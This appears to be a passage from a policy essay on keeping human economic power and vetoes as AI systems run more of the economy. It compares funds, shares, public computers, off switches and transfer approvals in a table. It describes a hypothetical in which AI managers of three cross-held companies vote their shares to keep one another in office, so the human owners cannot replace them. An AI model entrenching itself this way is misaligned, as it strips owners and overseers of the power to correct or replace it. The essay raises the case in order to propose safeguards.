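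This is a form of title, so its value depends on whether the owners can find another manager. They can also lose control while still owning everything. Suppose there are three AI-run companies, each holding 30% of the shares in each of the other two. People own the remaining 40% of each company, and all the profits eventually belong to them because the only other shareholders are the companies themselves. But the AI managers vote 60% of the shares in every company, so they can keep one another in office indefinitely. Laws that stop a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares may not apply, because none of the three owns a majority of another. A simple remedy would be to count only human-held shares in votes on who manages an AI-run company.

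The law could also require a person's approval for transfers that are very large or impossible to undo. Banks already set limits of this kind, and American law makes companies report large mergers and usually wait 30 days before completing them. Such a delay gives people time to object, even if nobody was watching when the decision was made.

The rule would have to be narrow. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled looked irreversible. If the same share applied to the city's 60,000 daily allocation decisions, officials would have to examine 480 a day, but ten officials can examine only 300. A spending threshold would shorten the list but miss cheap decisions with lasting effects, such as deleting the flood records or draining a reservoir. Delay can also cause harm if a floodgate has to open within the hour.

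The council could do more with less effort by applying the rule to the reserve itself. No AI system could sell the plant, pledge it as collateral or run down its fuel, and the councillors could do so only after two votes a year apart. That would protect the plant from a persuasive AI and a short-sighted council, though the rule would need an exception for using the fuel in an emergency.

*AI 2040* eventually does the reverse. Once researchers are confident that AI systems share human goals, around 2040 in the scenario, governments give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons so that no leader can launch them in a coup. People still make everyday policy. Discussing the scenario, one of its creators defends leaving most decisions to AI by that stage, but accepts that making AI systems wise enough may be very difficult. Trustworthy AI systems may guard irreversible decisions better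 than people do, but if the systems turn out to be untrustworthy, people will have given up their veto over decisions where mistakes can't be undone.

### Three tests

The city can compare all these schemes by asking whether people could still use their holdings after an AI failure, whether those holdings would keep up with a faster-growing AI economy, and whether a small group could take them.

| Scheme | What people get | After an AI failure | With slower human growth | Seizure by a few |
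|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Income | Works only if payments and shops do | Keeps up if the law links it to growth | Easy, through the budget |
| State fund | Income and indirect votes | Loses value with the economy | Keeps up if the state reinvests enough | Harder if the constitution protects it |
| Citizens' own shares | Income, votes, something to sell | Lose value with the economy | Keep up until people sell | Possible by buying cheaply |
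| Space claims | Something to sell | No help | Could keep up if somebody enforces them | Easy for whoever arrives first |
| Public computers | Compute to use | Work with their own power and staff | Fall behind without new chips | Possible for the agency in charge |
| Required shares of company compute | Services and published research | Mostly fail with the company | Keep up, as a percentage | Possible for the company |
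| Off switches | A veto | Replace nothing | Keep up if new chips have them | Easy for whoever holds the keys |
| Treaty limits | A joint veto | Replace nothing | Slow the AI economy itself | Either government can leave |
| AI-run companies | Income and the right to replace the AI | Stop until owners find a manager | Keep up if people stay the owners | Possible through cross-holdings |
| Approval of large transfers | A veto | Prevents some losses, replaces nothing | Needs thresholds that rise with the economy | Possible for whoever appoints the signatories |

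No scheme passes all three tests. Those that grow with the AI economy are invested in it, so they lose value when it fails. Public computers and the council's power plant can survive the failure, but they cost money every year and earn little. This is a reason to combine the two kinds of scheme. If the council put 600 million euros of its AI-managed wealth into a fund and spent 3% of it a year, as Norway's guideline allows, it would have 18 million euros, which is the first year's transfer needed to keep the reserve at a tenth of the city's wealth.

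The transfer would have to grow as the city grew richer. At the rates used earlier, it would rise by 9% a year, while a fund that earned 10% and paid out 3% would grow by only about 7%. The council would need to start with a larger fund or accept a slowly shrinking reserve. It would also have to keep several years' supply of fuel and spare parts, because the fund might be worth very little in the year the AI systems failed.

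Different people should control the fund and the plant, so that a group that captures one does not automatically control the other. The council should also write the yearly transfer into the city's charter along with the fund, because Alaskans protected only their fund's principal and lost the payment.
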